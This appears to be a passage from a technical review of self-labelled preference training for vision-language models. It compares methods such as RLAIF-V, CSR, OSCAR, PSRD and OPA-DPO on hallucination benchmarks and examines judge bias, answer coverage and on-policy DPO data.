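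Human references lowered GPT-4o's bias value to 0.55 but raised LLaVA-1.5 13B's to 2.36, so SIMA's use of a reference answer does not guarantee that it avoids self-preference. Using another model from the same family as the judge may not prevent it either, because LLaVA-1.5 also favoured captions by two of its successors, one of which reuses its connector and some of its training data. Koyama and colleagues reduced the bias by combining the scores of several models. A combination of five had a bias value of 0.15 and agreed with human ratings about as well as GPT-4o did, but a developer who uses it gives up self-labelling.

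A model's bias towards its own text should do less harm in self-labelling than in a contest between models. Both answers in a self-labelled pair come from the same model, so a fixed bonus would raise both scores equally and leave their order unchanged. But Koyama and colleagues suspect that the bonus varies because a judge gives higher scores to text it assigns a higher probability, and a model assigns different probabilities to its own answers. An answer with a false but probable detail could then get a larger bonus. Ranking answers by confidence has the same weakness. They can't test this with their data, because each model wrote only one caption per image. Turning claims into questions, as RLAIF-V does, removes the original wording and so probably some of the bonus, but it doesn't remove the language prior.

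## Training runs: hallucination before and after

The 12B version of RLAIF-V is the clearest test of training on self-labels. Yu and colleagues had OmniLMM 12B label its own answers over four rounds, with 4,000 requests per round. On Object HalBench, the share of detailed descriptions with an invented object fell from 19.4% to 4.5%.

| Test | OmniLMM 12B before | After training on its own labels | GPT-4V |
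|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, answers with a hallucination | 19.4% | 4.5% | 13.6% |
| MHumanEval, answers with a hallucination | 52.7% | 35.6% | 45.9% |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | 36.5% | 32.3% | 28.1% |
| AMBER, accuracy on yes-or-no questions | 86.5% | 88.0% | 83.4% |
| RefoMB, trustworthiness win rate | 44.7% | 58.1% | 50.0% |
| RefoMB, overall win rate | 18.5% | 28.3% | 50.0% |
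| MMStar, general ability | 39.7 | 40.9 | 50.4 |

Lower scores are better in the three hallucination rows, and higher scores are better in the rest. MMStar consists of 1,500 difficult questions from six older benchmarks, and the small increase in its score suggests the training did not damage the model's general ability.

### Why the gain shrinks away from common objects

In relative terms, the hallucination rate fell by 77% on Object HalBench, 32% on MHumanEval and 11% on MMHal-Bench. Object HalBench covers only the 80 kinds of object in COCO. Yu and colleagues' training requests included COCO photographs and prompts for long descriptions, so this test closely resembles the training task. Human readers in MHumanEval look for errors of any kind, and MMHal-Bench includes questions about counting, comparison and relations.

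The MHumanEval results allow a rough estimate of how many descriptions contained an error of any kind. The percentages correspond to 77 faulty answers out of 146 before training and 52 after. Of the 146 items, 96 come from MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 found 35 faulty answers before training and 31 after. If the human readers had agreed with GPT-4 on those 96, the number of faulty descriptions among the other 50 would have fallen from 42 to 21. That would be a large improvement, but readers would still have found an error in 42% of the descriptions after training, while Object HalBench detects an invented object in 4.5%.

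The model's verdicts also seem less reliable about objects' attributes and relations than about whether an object exists. In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, Han, Hao and colleagues (2025) had two LLaVA models answer short yes-or-no questions about their own descriptions, and checked 100 replies from each by hand. LLaVA-1.5 7B's "no" answers were right 94% of the time about the existence of objects, 80% about their attributes and 77% about relations between them. For its "yes" answers, the figures were 97%, 82% and 74%.

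These percentages are based on few replies of each kind, but they help fill a gap in the evidence on labels. Chen and colleagues measured how often the same model rejected objects it had invented (about 55 out of 143), but not how often it rejected real ones. If 94% of its rejections are right, those 55 correct rejections would come with three or four mistaken ones, far fewer than the 55 it would take to cancel the benefit of checking.

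Another reason is that short answers yield fewer labels. An answer such as "Three people" contains one claim, so two sampled answers often have the same number of rejected claims and can't form a pair. Han and colleagues found that short answers contained too few facts to compare, so they had the model write a relevant description before each answer. Short answers also contain less to correct, since models hallucinate much more when a question calls for a long answer, as Yu and colleagues observed in *RLHF-V*.

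However, the RefoMB results don't fit an explanation based only on objects. On its test split of 261 instructions, the trustworthiness win rate for questions about relations rose from 35.5% to 56.6%, more than the rise from 54.1% to 65.6% for fine details such as objects and their colours. For reading text in images, the rate fell from 33.9% to 32.1%. Only 28 questions concern text, so the small decrease means little, but there is no sign that the training helped.

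### The comparison with GPT-4V

The title of the RLAIF-V paper claims "Super GPT-4V Trustworthiness". The 12B model scored better than GPT-4V on Object HalBench, MHumanEval, AMBER's yes-or-no questions and RefoMB's trustworthiness comparison. GPT-4V remained ahead on MMHal-Bench, MMStar and RefoMB's overall comparison, which also measures helpfulness.

The four leads vary in strength as evidence. On AMBER, OmniLMM was already 3.1 points ahead of GPT-4V before any preference training. On MHumanEval, the lead amounts to 15 answers out of 146. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 22 points, so chance could account for it. The trustworthiness win rate of 58.1% comes from RefoMB's development split, which has 99 instructions. On the larger test split it was 54.8%, about 1.5 standard errors above 50%. The lead on Object HalBench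 is convincingly large, but that benchmark covers only common objects.

GPT-4V also dates from 2023, so a win over it does not show how a self-trained 12B model would compare with the leading systems of 2026.

### CSR and plain self-judging

Zhou and colleagues compared CSR with a baseline that applies the text-only self-rewarding method to images. In this baseline, LLaVA-1.5 scores each of its own answers as a whole, without CLIP.

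| Model | Captions with an invented object (CHAIR$_s$) | POPE | LLaVA-W | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 48.8% | 85.9 | 63.4 | 30.5 |
| 7B after self-judging | 24.0% | 86.9 | 61.2 | 31.4 |
| 7B after CSR | 21.0% | 87.0 | 71.1 | 33.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 48.3% | 85.9 | 70.7 | 35.4 |
| 13B after self-judging | 37.0% | 86.6 | 65.6 | 35.3 |
| 13B after CSR | 28.0% | 87.3 | 74.7 | 37.8 |

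For the 7B model, plain self-judging achieved most of CSR's reduction in hallucinated objects and scored almost the same on POPE. For the 13B model, it achieved a little over half of CSR's reduction. These results are better than one would expect, given how poorly open models' scores for whole answers match human judgments.

The difference is clearest on LLaVA-W, a set of 60 open-ended questions about varied images that call for conversation, detailed description and reasoning, with GPT-4 as the judge. Self-judging lowered the score at both model sizes, by 2.2 and 5.1 points, while CSR raised it by 7.7 and 4.0. With only 60 questions, the 2.2-point drop could easily be noise, but the larger model's 5.1-point drop is less likely to be. A model can mention fewer imaginary objects and still give worse answers overall. Self-judging may lower scores because a model grading its own text rewards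 safe, conventional answers, although Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

Chen and colleagues also report much weaker results for a baseline called "Self-Rewarding", which lowered LLaVA-1.5 7B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 49.0% to 38.4%. This baseline uses OSCAR's hallucination check with an ordinary beam search, so it has little in common with the other method of that name.

### Other runs on LLaVA-1.5

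OSCAR's tree search reduced hallucination further. For the 7B model, the rate on Object HalBench fell from 49.0% to 27.6%, and the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination fell from 31.2% to 17.2%. The 13B model improved far more, from 44.8% to 5.4% on Object HalBench and from 30.3% to 8.0% on AMBER. POPE scores again changed by less than a point for both models. On MM-Vet, a test of general ability, the 7B model rose from 32.5 to 34.6 and the 13B model fell from 37.6 to 36.5. OSCAR's use of human object lists resembles Object HalBench's scoring, so the 5.4% is less impressive than it looks.

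*Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that SENA's final model hallucinated in 20.5% of AMBER descriptions. Tan and colleagues, who developed SENA, measured 35.1% for LLaVA-1.5 7B. For SIMA, in which the model compares its answers with a reference text, Chen and colleagues report hallucination rates of 26.1% on AMBER and 40.9% on Object HalBench.

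Comparisons across papers are difficult because papers can report different baselines for the same model. Chen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both report a hallucination rate of 35.8% on AMBER for STIC, which rejects answers to misleading prompts. But Chen and colleagues report 31.2% for LLaVA-1.5 7B before training, so STIC appears to have made it worse, while Zhang and colleagues report 36.4%, so STIC appears to have helped slightly.

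The same untrained model's reported hallucination rate varies just as much on other tests. On Object HalBench, it is 46.3% in Zhang and colleagues' paper, 49.0% in Chen and colleagues', 53.6% in Han and colleagues' and 54.5% in Yu and colleagues'. On MMHal-Bench, Han and colleagues report 51.0%, Yu and colleagues 63.5% and Zhang and colleagues 76%. Different prompts, length limits and versions of the GPT-4 judge may all contribute. The 25-point gap on MMHal-Bench is larger than most of the improvements these papers report on that test. Before-and-after figures from the same experiment are therefore much more informative than a ranking of methods from different papers.

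### Newer base models

LLaVA-1.5, released in 2023, is still the usual subject of these experiments. Chen and colleagues trained it with OSCAR in 2026, although they had access to the much stronger Qwen3-VL 8B and used it to write training text for a comparison.

Han and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether the gains carry over to other models, because they applied one procedure to four models. The procedure resembles a single round of RLAIF-V with the trained model as its own labeller. The model writes three answers to each request. The requests cover 50,000 COCO photographs and about 18,000 questions from existing collections, without the human captions or answers. The main difference from RLAIF-V is how the procedure turns claims into questions. For descriptions, a program extracts the nouns and puts each into a fixed question, such as "Is there a knife in the image?" For answers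 to questions, GPT-4 extracts claims about attributes and relations.

GPT-4 doesn't see the image or judge any claim, but its role means that the procedure is not entirely free of outside models.

| Model | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench | AMBER descriptions | MMBench (general ability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 53.6% → 4.7% | 51.0% → 44.8% | 36.4% → 10.3% | 62.5 → 64.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 17.3% → 4.9% | 43.8% → 36.5% | 49.5% → 32.4% | 63.1 → 68.3 |
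| LLaVA-LLaMA3 8B | 12.1% → 7.7% | 49.0% → 43.8% | 30.3% → 23.5% | 72.1 → 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 15.1% → 11.5% | 39.6% → 36.5% | 26.6% → 25.2% | 82.4 → 82.5 |

Every hallucination rate fell, and no model lost general ability on MMBench. But the benefit was much smaller for Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest model. Its rate on Object HalBench fell by 24%, compared with 91% for LLaVA-1.5. It improved by only 1.4 points on AMBER's descriptions, or about 14 out of 1,004, and by three answers on MMHal-Bench.

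LLaVA-NeXT started at a similar rate on Object HalBench and improved far more, so a lack of room for improvement doesn't explain Qwen2.5-VL's smaller improvement. A stronger model's remaining errors may be ones it also confirms when asked. The training settings also differed. Han and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters in each model, and the rank they used for Qwen2.5-VL was a quarter of the rank for LLaVA-1.5. Telling these explanations apart would require a run with equal settings.

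The table also shows how narrow Object HalBench is. The trained LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated less than half as often as the trained Qwen2.5-VL on that test, but it hallucinated more often on MMHal-Bench and scored far lower on MMBench. Its 4.7% rate on Object HalBench therefore doesn't show that the older model is more reliable in general.

### A shift towards answering "no"

Qwen2.5-VL improved most clearly on AMBER's yes-or-no questions, where its accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.7%. LLaVA-1.5 7B's accuracy on them rose from 72.0% to 80.4%, though Han and colleagues' detailed results suggest that part of this gain came from answering "no" more often.

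AMBER's questions about relations ask whether two objects touch. After training, LLaVA-1.5 correctly denied 86.8% of the false relations, up from 60.2%. But only 54.5% of its "no" answers were right, down from 72.0%, and its overall accuracy on these questions fell from 73.9% to 64.5%. These figures imply that "no" is the correct answer to about 41% of the relation questions, and that the share of true relations the model wrongly denied rose from about 17% to about 51%.

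By the same calculation, wrong denials of attributes rose from 7% to 24%. Accuracy on attributes still improved, from 72.0% to 76.5%, because the model rejected many more false ones. The correct answer to every AMBER existence question is "no", so answering "no" more often can only raise accuracy. Existence accuracy rose from 71.5% to 91.7%, but the test doesn't show how much of that gain came from better use of the image.

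F1 on relations rose slightly, from 65.6 to 67.0, while accuracy dropped by more than nine points, so F1 alone doesn't show the problem. The change also matters for labelling, because a model that denies half of all true relations would label such claims poorly in another round.

### Use in released models

Developers have also used this kind of training outside research comparisons. *MiniCPM-V* (2024), the technical report on a family of open models small enough to run on a phone, describes RLAIF-V as the remedy for hallucination. One reason the report gives for using the model's own answers is efficiency, since the preferences then concern text the model actually produces.

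However, the scores in this procedure can come from any open model, so using the procedure for a release doesn't show that self-labels were sufficient. Yu and colleagues also trained two earlier MiniCPM-V models and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 on the pairs from OmniLMM's first round of labelling itself, which gave these four models outside feedback. Hallucination fell in all four, in some cases by more than it did in OmniLMM.

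### Choosing among several answers

The preferences a model has learned can also be used outside training. Yu and colleagues use the implied reward from DPO for best-of-N selection, in which the model writes $N$ answers and the user receives the one with the highest score. Dividing the reward by the number of tokens turns it into $\beta$ times the average log ratio per token.

Suppose one kitchen description has 20 tokens with an average log ratio of −0.05, and another has 60 tokens with an average of −0.03. The sums are −1.0 and −1.8, so the short description scores higher unless the sums are divided by length, even though training lowered the probability of the long one's tokens by less on average. After the division, the long description scores higher. In an experiment with 64 answers from LLaVA-1.5 7B, selecting without the division gave answers 7.7 words shorter than ordinary samples,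 while selecting with it gave answers 3.9 words longer.

When RLAIF-V 12B generated 16 answers per request instead of one, its hallucination rate fell from 35.6% to 29.5% on MHumanEval, a difference of nine answers. On MMHal-Bench it fell from 32.3% to 26.0%, a difference of six answers, which put it slightly below GPT-4V's rate. On Object HalBench, the rate stayed at 4.5%. On RefoMB's test split, the trustworthiness win rate rose from 54.8% to 56.9%, while the overall win rate fell from 25.9% to 25.2%. The effect is probably real, since most of the hallucination measures moved in the same direction, but it is modest for sixteen times as much generated text.

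The reward also helped to select answers from LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen-VL-Chat, which shows that it isn't limited to text from the model it came from. It worked better than choosing the answer to which RLAIF-V 12B or OmniLMM assigned the highest probability, so the comparison with the reference model adds information beyond confidence alone. But it can't add knowledge that was missing from the labels. If OmniLMM always confirmed wall clocks in kitchens while labelling, nothing in the training would have taught the reward to penalise them.

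### Correcting an answer while the model writes it

Zhang and colleagues developed Phase-wise Self-Reward Decoding (PSRD), which intervenes while the model is writing an answer, unlike best-of-N selection, which chooses among complete answers. A "phase" is a short, coherent piece of text between delimiters, such as "a clock on the wall". In 500 descriptions by LLaVA-1.5 7B, they found that hallucinations were most frequent at the start of each phase, where the model chooses a new thing to describe.

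Asking the multimodal model to judge every phrase during training would be too slow, so a small reward model is trained on its judgements beforehand. The multimodal model describes images under four conditions, which combine a clear or noised image with an ordinary prompt or one that invites speculation. It then checks each phrase against the clear image and gives the probability that the phrase is grounded ($p^+$) or hallucinated ($p^-$). The reward model starts as a copy of CLIP and learns to give grounded phrases a higher similarity to the image than hallucinated ones. Each pair of phrases is weighted by $p^+p^-$, where $p^+$ comes from the grounded phrase and $p^-$ from the hallucinated one. If the multimodal model is 90% sure that a sink is in the image and 80% sure that a clock is not, the weight is 0.72. At 60% and 50%, it is 0.30.

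When the model answers a real request, the reward model scores each phase as follows:

1. If the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the text stands.
2. Otherwise, the system tries other probable first tokens for the phase and keeps the one that leads to the highest score.
3. If that score is still too low, the system applies a contrastive penalty to the model's choice of tokens, with a strength $\alpha$. It tries a small value $\delta$ and estimates from the change in score how much more it needs:

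$$\alpha_{\text{next}} = \delta + \eta\,\frac{\tau - R(\delta)}{m}, \qquad m = \frac{R(\delta) - R(0)}{\delta}$$

Here $R$ is the score at a given strength, and $\eta$ is a factor of at least 1. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.30, the score is 0.20 without a penalty and 0.24 at $\delta = 0.5$, and $\eta$ is 1. The slope $m$ is then 0.08, and the next strength to try is $0.5 + 0.06/0.08 = 1.25$. If the estimate is unreliable, the system uses the best phase it has tried.

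For LLaVA-1.5 7B, PSRD lowered the hallucination rate from 46.3% to 10.1% on Object HalBench, from 36.4% to 20.1% on AMBER's descriptions and from 76% to 49% on MMHal-Bench. The multimodal model's parameters never change, so the improvement must come from the reward model and the search. This supports the idea that a model's judgments of its own phrases contain useful information. But those judgments reach the decoder through CLIP, which was already good at matching text to images, and the results above don't separate CLIP's contribution from theirs.

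### Weaknesses in the tests

Several tests share material with the training data. Han and colleagues trained on COCO photographs, and Yu and colleagues did so in part. CSR and OSCAR take their images from LLaVA's instruction data, which also uses COCO. Even if no test photograph appears in training, the model trains on similar scenes and on the same common objects that CHAIR and Object HalBench count. AMBER is a useful check because models are unlikely to have seen its images. LLaVA-1.5's fall from 36.4% to 10.3% on AMBER shows that training on self-labels can reduce hallucination on new images, but Qwen2.5-VL improved only slightly, so a large reduction can't be assumed.

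POPE gives little information about these methods, because CSR, self-judging and OSCAR each changed scores by only about 0.1 to 1.4 points. Its answer key also depends on object labels, which can be incomplete. If a labeller overlooked a cup at the edge of a photograph, a model that correctly reports the cup is marked wrong. A 1% error rate in the answer key would be as large as many of the differences between methods.

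On MMHal-Bench, GPT-4 scores each answer from 0 to 6, and Han and colleagues count a score of 2 or less as a hallucination. A slightly stricter judge can therefore reclassify many answers as hallucinations, which may help explain the range from 51% to 76% for one model. When Yu and colleagues compared pairs of answers by their MMHal-Bench scores, 34 out of 100 pairs tied, compared with 9 for RefoMB. Small changes on this test, such as OmniLMM's improvement of four answers, may not reflect a real change in the model.

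### Whether the models hallucinate less because they say less

A model can reduce its errors by describing less of the image. AMBER makes it possible to estimate how much of the improvement comes from this, because it reports Cover, the share of visible objects mentioned, alongside CHAIR. For every 100 visible objects, the number of invented ones is approximately

$$\text{Cover} \times \frac{\text{CHAIR}}{1 - \text{CHAIR}}$$

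with Cover in percent. The formula is only approximate because both scores are averages over descriptions. LLaVA-1.5 7B, with a Cover of 51.4% and a CHAIR of 7.8%, mentions about 51 real objects and 4.3 invented ones. The last two columns below give the change after training or, for PSRD, after correction during writing.

| Run | CHAIR | Cover | Real objects lost, per 100 visible | Invented objects avoided, per 100 visible |
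|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 7B | 7.8 → 2.0 | 51.4 → 50.2 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Han and colleagues, LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 7.9 → 5.5 | 63.1 → 59.7 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| OSCAR, LLaVA-1.5 7B | 7.6 → 4.5 | 49.6 → 45.7 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| OSCAR, LLaVA-1.5 13B | 6.4 → 2.6 | 50.9 → 47.6 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| SENA, LLaVA-1.5 7B | 7.6 → 4.9 | 51.8 → 49.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| PSRD, LLaVA-1.5 7B | 7.8 → 3.9 | 51.0 → 48.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

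In five of the six runs, the descriptions lost more real objects than invented ones. The exception is Han and colleagues' run on LLaVA-1.5, even with the lower starting CHAIR of 6.5 reported elsewhere in their paper. Saying less is therefore part of the improvement, but it can't be the main part. LLaVA-1.5 mentions about twelve real objects for each invented one, so leaving out objects at random would have lost about twelve real ones for each invention avoided, not one or two. Most of the models learned to leave out doubtful objects, some of which were really there.

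Whether that is a good trade depends on the use. For a blind user asking what is in a room, an invented step may be worse than a missing vase, but a missing step could be worse than either. None of these scores weights objects by importance. They also don't measure vagueness about details such as number or color, so replacing "three red chairs" with "some chairs" doesn't worsen a description's CHAIR or Cover score.

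Yu and colleagues report no Cover score for RLAIF-V 12B, but its answers probably did not become much less informative, because its overall win rate on RefoMB's larger test split also rose, from 16.5% to 25.9%.

A method can reduce hallucination without reducing coverage. Zhang and colleagues list MRGD, another method that works during writing. With it, LLaVA-1.5 7B had a CHAIR of 4.4% and a Cover of 62.5%, 11.5 points above their Cover for the unmodified model. GPT-4V had a similar CHAIR of 4.6% and a Cover of 67.1%. But 30.7% of its descriptions contained a hallucination, three times the rate of Han and colleagues' trained LLaVA-1.5, partly because a description that mentions more objects has more chances to contain a mistake.

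## Controlled comparisons: self-labels against labels from humans and stronger models

A model that hallucinates less after training on its own labels may have improved for other reasons, since the same training also gives it more practice on images and usually uses answers it wrote itself. To find the cause, researchers have to change one factor and hold the others fixed. Several teams have done this with small open models, but most of their experiments vary who writes the answers or which outside model judges them. Few test whether it matters that the model judges itself.

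### Changing the labeller

Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on preference pairs from four sources. The first results column gives the share of Object HalBench descriptions that include an invented object. The other two columns give results on AMBER's yes-or-no questions.

| Source of the labels | Object HalBench | AMBER accuracy | AMBER F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 54.5% | 73.5% | 77.7 |
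| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, claim by claim | 20.6% | 80.5% | 86.0 |
| OmniLMM 12B, claim by claim | 33.0% | 75.2% | 78.2 |
| GPT-4V, ratings from VLFeedback | 37.9% | 72.8% | 82.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, one score per answer | 53.1% | 73.5% | 77.7 |

The two rows for LLaVA-NeXT 34B give the cleanest contrast because only the scoring procedure changed. With one score per answer, training brought almost no improvement, and neither AMBER score changed. LLaVA-1.5 wrote the answers in this run too, so a model doesn't benefit from training on its own answers if the labels are poor.

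Replacing the 34B labeller with the 12B one raised the hallucination rate on Object HalBench by 12.4 points. The benchmark has 300 images, so this difference is more than three standard errors. The human checks of the labels were probably too small to show which labeller was more accurate, so this training result is better evidence that the larger one is.

None of these labellers is LLaVA-1.5 7B, so the table contains no self-labels. Even OmniLMM 12B, the smaller labeller, hallucinates far less than LLaVA-1.5 on this test. The table compares only outside labellers and does not show what would happen if the 7B model did the labelling.

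A model can end up hallucinating less than the labeller whose feedback it was trained on. The main RLAIF-V experiment trained LLaVA-1.5 7B for four rounds with LLaVA-NeXT 34B as the labeller. The trained model's hallucination rate was 10.5%, compared with 12.6% for the labeller. On MHumanEval, human readers found hallucinations in 44.5% of the trained model's answers and 53.4% of the labeller's.

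### Why GPT-4V's ratings trained worse

People agreed with 92.3% of the GPT-4V labels and 90.0% of the OmniLMM labels, yet the GPT-4V labels led to more hallucination. The most likely reason is a difference in which models wrote the answers. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) groups VLFeedback with methods in which an expert model ranks answers from existing multimodal models. GPT-4V may have judged those answers well, but many of their mistakes were not ones that LLaVA-1.5 makes.

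This comparison can't establish that explanation, because more than one thing changed. GPT-4V also rated answers for helpfulness, so its labels taught something besides accuracy about the image. The difference on Object HalBench is 4.9 points, only a little more than one standard error, and the F1 scores favour GPT-4V's labels. (As in Han and colleagues' results on relations, a higher F1 with a lower accuracy may only mean that the model says "no" more often.)

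*mDPO* (2024) points to another weakness in these pairs. It reports training Bunny, a 3B model, with DPO on 10,000 of them, once with the images and once without. On MMHal-Bench, the version trained without images did as well or slightly better. Whatever the model learned from the pairs, it could learn from the text alone. Learning to prefer fuller or more careful-sounding answers would produce that result, but would do little to stop the model from describing a clock that isn't in the image.

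### Changing who writes the answers

In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues kept the requests fixed, taking them all from the RLHF-V data set, and again trained LLaVA-1.5 7B. They compared three kinds of pair:

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Object HalBench | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5's own | LLaVA-1.5's own | 10.1% | 80.1% |
| Human-corrected text | LLaVA-1.5's own | 25.7% | 73.3% |
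| Human-corrected text | The same text before correction | 28.5% | 76.4% |

The first two rows differ only in the chosen answers. The human-corrected answers and their labels in the second row were more accurate, but the hallucination rate rose from 10.1% to 25.7%. LLaVA-NeXT 34B provided the first row's labels, so the comparison shows an advantage from using the model's own answers, not its own judgement.

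Yu and colleagues suggest that the mixed pairs teach differences in style. For example, if LLaVA-1.5 usually opens with "The image features" and the human-corrected texts rarely do, DPO can lower its loss on nearly every pair by making that opening less probable, without using the photograph.

Style can't be the whole explanation. In the third row, people had changed only the false segments, so the two answers in a pair share nearly all their wording, yet the result was no better than with mixed pairs. In both the second and third rows, LLaVA-1.5 didn't write the chosen answer.

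Yu and colleagues explain the third row differently, arguing that models make different mistakes. Muffin wrote 38.7% of the original answers in the RLHF-V data and the first version of LLaVA wrote 28.8%, while LLaVA-1.5 7B wrote none. The team compared the models' weaknesses by correlating their scores across the eight question types in MMHal-Bench. The correlation with LLaVA-1.5 was −0.09 for Muffin, −0.08 for the first LLaVA and 0.81 for OmniLMM. If these differences are real, they would help explain why OmniLMM's pairs also reduced hallucination in LLaVA-1.5, although another model had written them. But each correlation is based on eight question types, and the 95% intervals for Muffin (about −0.75 to 0.66) and OmniLMM (about 0.25 to 0.96) overlap.

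The human-corrected pairs were not useless. They roughly halved LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate from 54.5%, and adding them to RLAIF-V's pairs improved the results further.

### Two later tests with outside judges

Yu, Xu and colleagues made nearly the same swap with a different labeller. They trained Qwen2-VL 7B to classify whole answers as hallucinated or not, using 8,400 answers that DeepSeek-V3, a large text model, had annotated. The classifier also received the correct answer from the data set. After a first round of training on ground-truth answers, LLaVA-1.5 7B wrote five answers per request, and the classifier picked the best and worst.

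With these pairs, the rate on Object HalBench was 13.7%. When the researchers replaced the chosen answers with ground-truth ones and kept everything else the same, it was 24.3%. On MMHal-Bench, the rates were 34% and 48%, a difference of about 13 answers out of 96. In both experiments, the Object HalBench rate was 10 to 16 points higher when the model had not written the chosen answers.

The same team also tested less meaningful labels while keeping the answers on-policy. Their method drops a request if all five answers contain hallucinations or if none does, because a pair from such a request can't contrast a clean answer with a faulty one. Keeping those requests almost doubled the amount of data, but the hallucination rate rose from 13.7% to 19.0% on Object HalBench and from 34% to 65% on MMHal-Bench.

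Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, changed the writer of both answers in every pair, which removes the difference in style within a pair. Their method, ViPSy, gives the writer a hint about the image:

1. LLaVA-1.5 7B captions a photograph several times, and an image generator draws a new picture from each caption.
2. Qwen2.5-VL 72B, a much larger multimodal model, notes which objects appear in both the photograph and each drawn picture, and combines its notes into one hint.
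3. The writer receives the photograph and the hint, and produces eight descriptions.
4. The 72B model picks the description that best fits the photograph and the one that fits it worst.
5. LLaVA-1.5 trains on the pair with DPO, without the hint.

Nam and Jeong then varied only the writer in the third step. The scores below average five error measures from Object HalBench and AMBER, and lower is better:

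| Who wrote the eight descriptions | Average error score |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.24 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, the model in training | 3.72 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 11.22 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.64 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 16.00 |

LLaVA-1.5's own descriptions scored 7.14 without the hint, better than any stronger model's descriptions with it. The choice of judge made little difference. Qwen3-VL 30B made the same selections as the usual judge in 98.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 95.8%, and training on their selections gave similar results.

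One objection is that strong models make few mistakes, so the best and worst of eight descriptions by GPT-5 mini may both be accurate. Any model trained on that label would then learn little about hallucination. The result would reflect how much the two answers differ in accuracy, as well as how far they are from LLaVA-1.5's usual text.

### The case for on-policy answers

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, trace the effect to the penalty that keeps a model close to its reference model. They call an answer on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above some small threshold, whoever wrote it. DPO's optimal solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so an answer with almost no probability at the start stays improbable even if its reward is high.

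Suppose that under the reference model, one of its own sentences about a bare wall is $10^{-4}$ times as probable as its usual sentence with the clock, and an expert's wording is $10^{-20}$ times as probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of 1 over the clock sentence multiplies both ratios by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The model's own sentence about the bare wall becomes about twice as probable as the one with the clock, but the expert's wording is still only about $2 \times 10^{-16}$ times as probable, so the model will almost never write it.

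The gradient leads to the same problem. DPO weights each pair by

$$\sigma\big(-\beta\,[\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)]\big)$$

which is 0.5 at the start and shrinks as the model learns to separate the answers. If training raises the log probability of the expert's sentence from −60 to −30 and leaves the rejected answer alone, the weight falls to 0.05. The pair has almost stopped influencing the model, although the model would still write that sentence only once in about ten trillion attempts.

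Yang and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that a model can never learn such answers with this objective. A language model gives every text a nonzero probability, so the penalty is large but finite. Its parameters also affect many answers at once, so a pair in an expert's wording can still make the word "clock" less probable in the model's own sentences. The human-corrected pairs did reduce hallucination. The threshold is also hard to apply to long answers, since a 60-token description with an average probability of 0.8 per token has a total probability of about one in 650,000.

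Measurements support a milder version of the argument. Yang and colleagues took 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised and found that DPO alone barely changed the probability the model assigned to them. *P²-DPO* (2026) uses a score to estimate how far preference pairs lie from a base model, and large negative values predict slow learning. RLHF-V's pairs averaged −58.5, compared with 12.4 and 45.6 for two kinds of pair made from on-policy answers. The comparison did not include training a model on each kind of pair to test this prediction.

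### OPA-DPO: moving the model towards the corrections

If the trouble is that the preferred answers are too improbable under the model being trained, a developer can also make them more probable before preference training. In Yang and colleagues' method, On-Policy Alignment DPO (OPA-DPO), LLaVA-1.5 first answers 4,800 requests, and GPT-4V corrects the false sentences with as few changes as possible. Ordinary fine-tuning on the corrected answers and the data set's reference answers then makes both more probable. The fine-tuned model becomes the reference model for DPO.

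GPT-4V produces all the labels and corrections, so the experiment varies the distance without any self-labelling. The table gives the share of descriptions with a hallucination. The last row is the calculated result of combining the two stages, assuming each removes the same proportion of errors as it did alone.

| Training | 7B, AMBER | 7B, Object HalBench | 13B, AMBER | 13B, Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
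| None | 34.7% | 55.7% | 31.8% | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 28.0% | 21.4% | 31.3% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 23.0% | 27.5% | 32.7% |
| Both | 11.6% | 13.0% | 12.8% | 16.3% |
| Both, if the effects were independent | 15.1% | 11.6% | 18.5% | 20.1% |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that adding the fine-tuning stage cut hallucination by about half compared with DPO alone. Most of that reduction is to be expected, because fine-tuning works well by itself. But in three of the four columns, the combination did better than it would have if the two effects were independent, which suggests that fine-tuning also made DPO more effective.

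Their measurements of how far the model moved have a similar complication. For the 7B model, the average divergence from the original was 0.04 after DPO alone, 0.28 after fine-tuning alone and 0.37 after both. They take this as a sign that DPO can't move the model far enough to reach the corrected answers. But fine-tuning started with a learning rate 20 times that of DPO, which would move the model further in any case.

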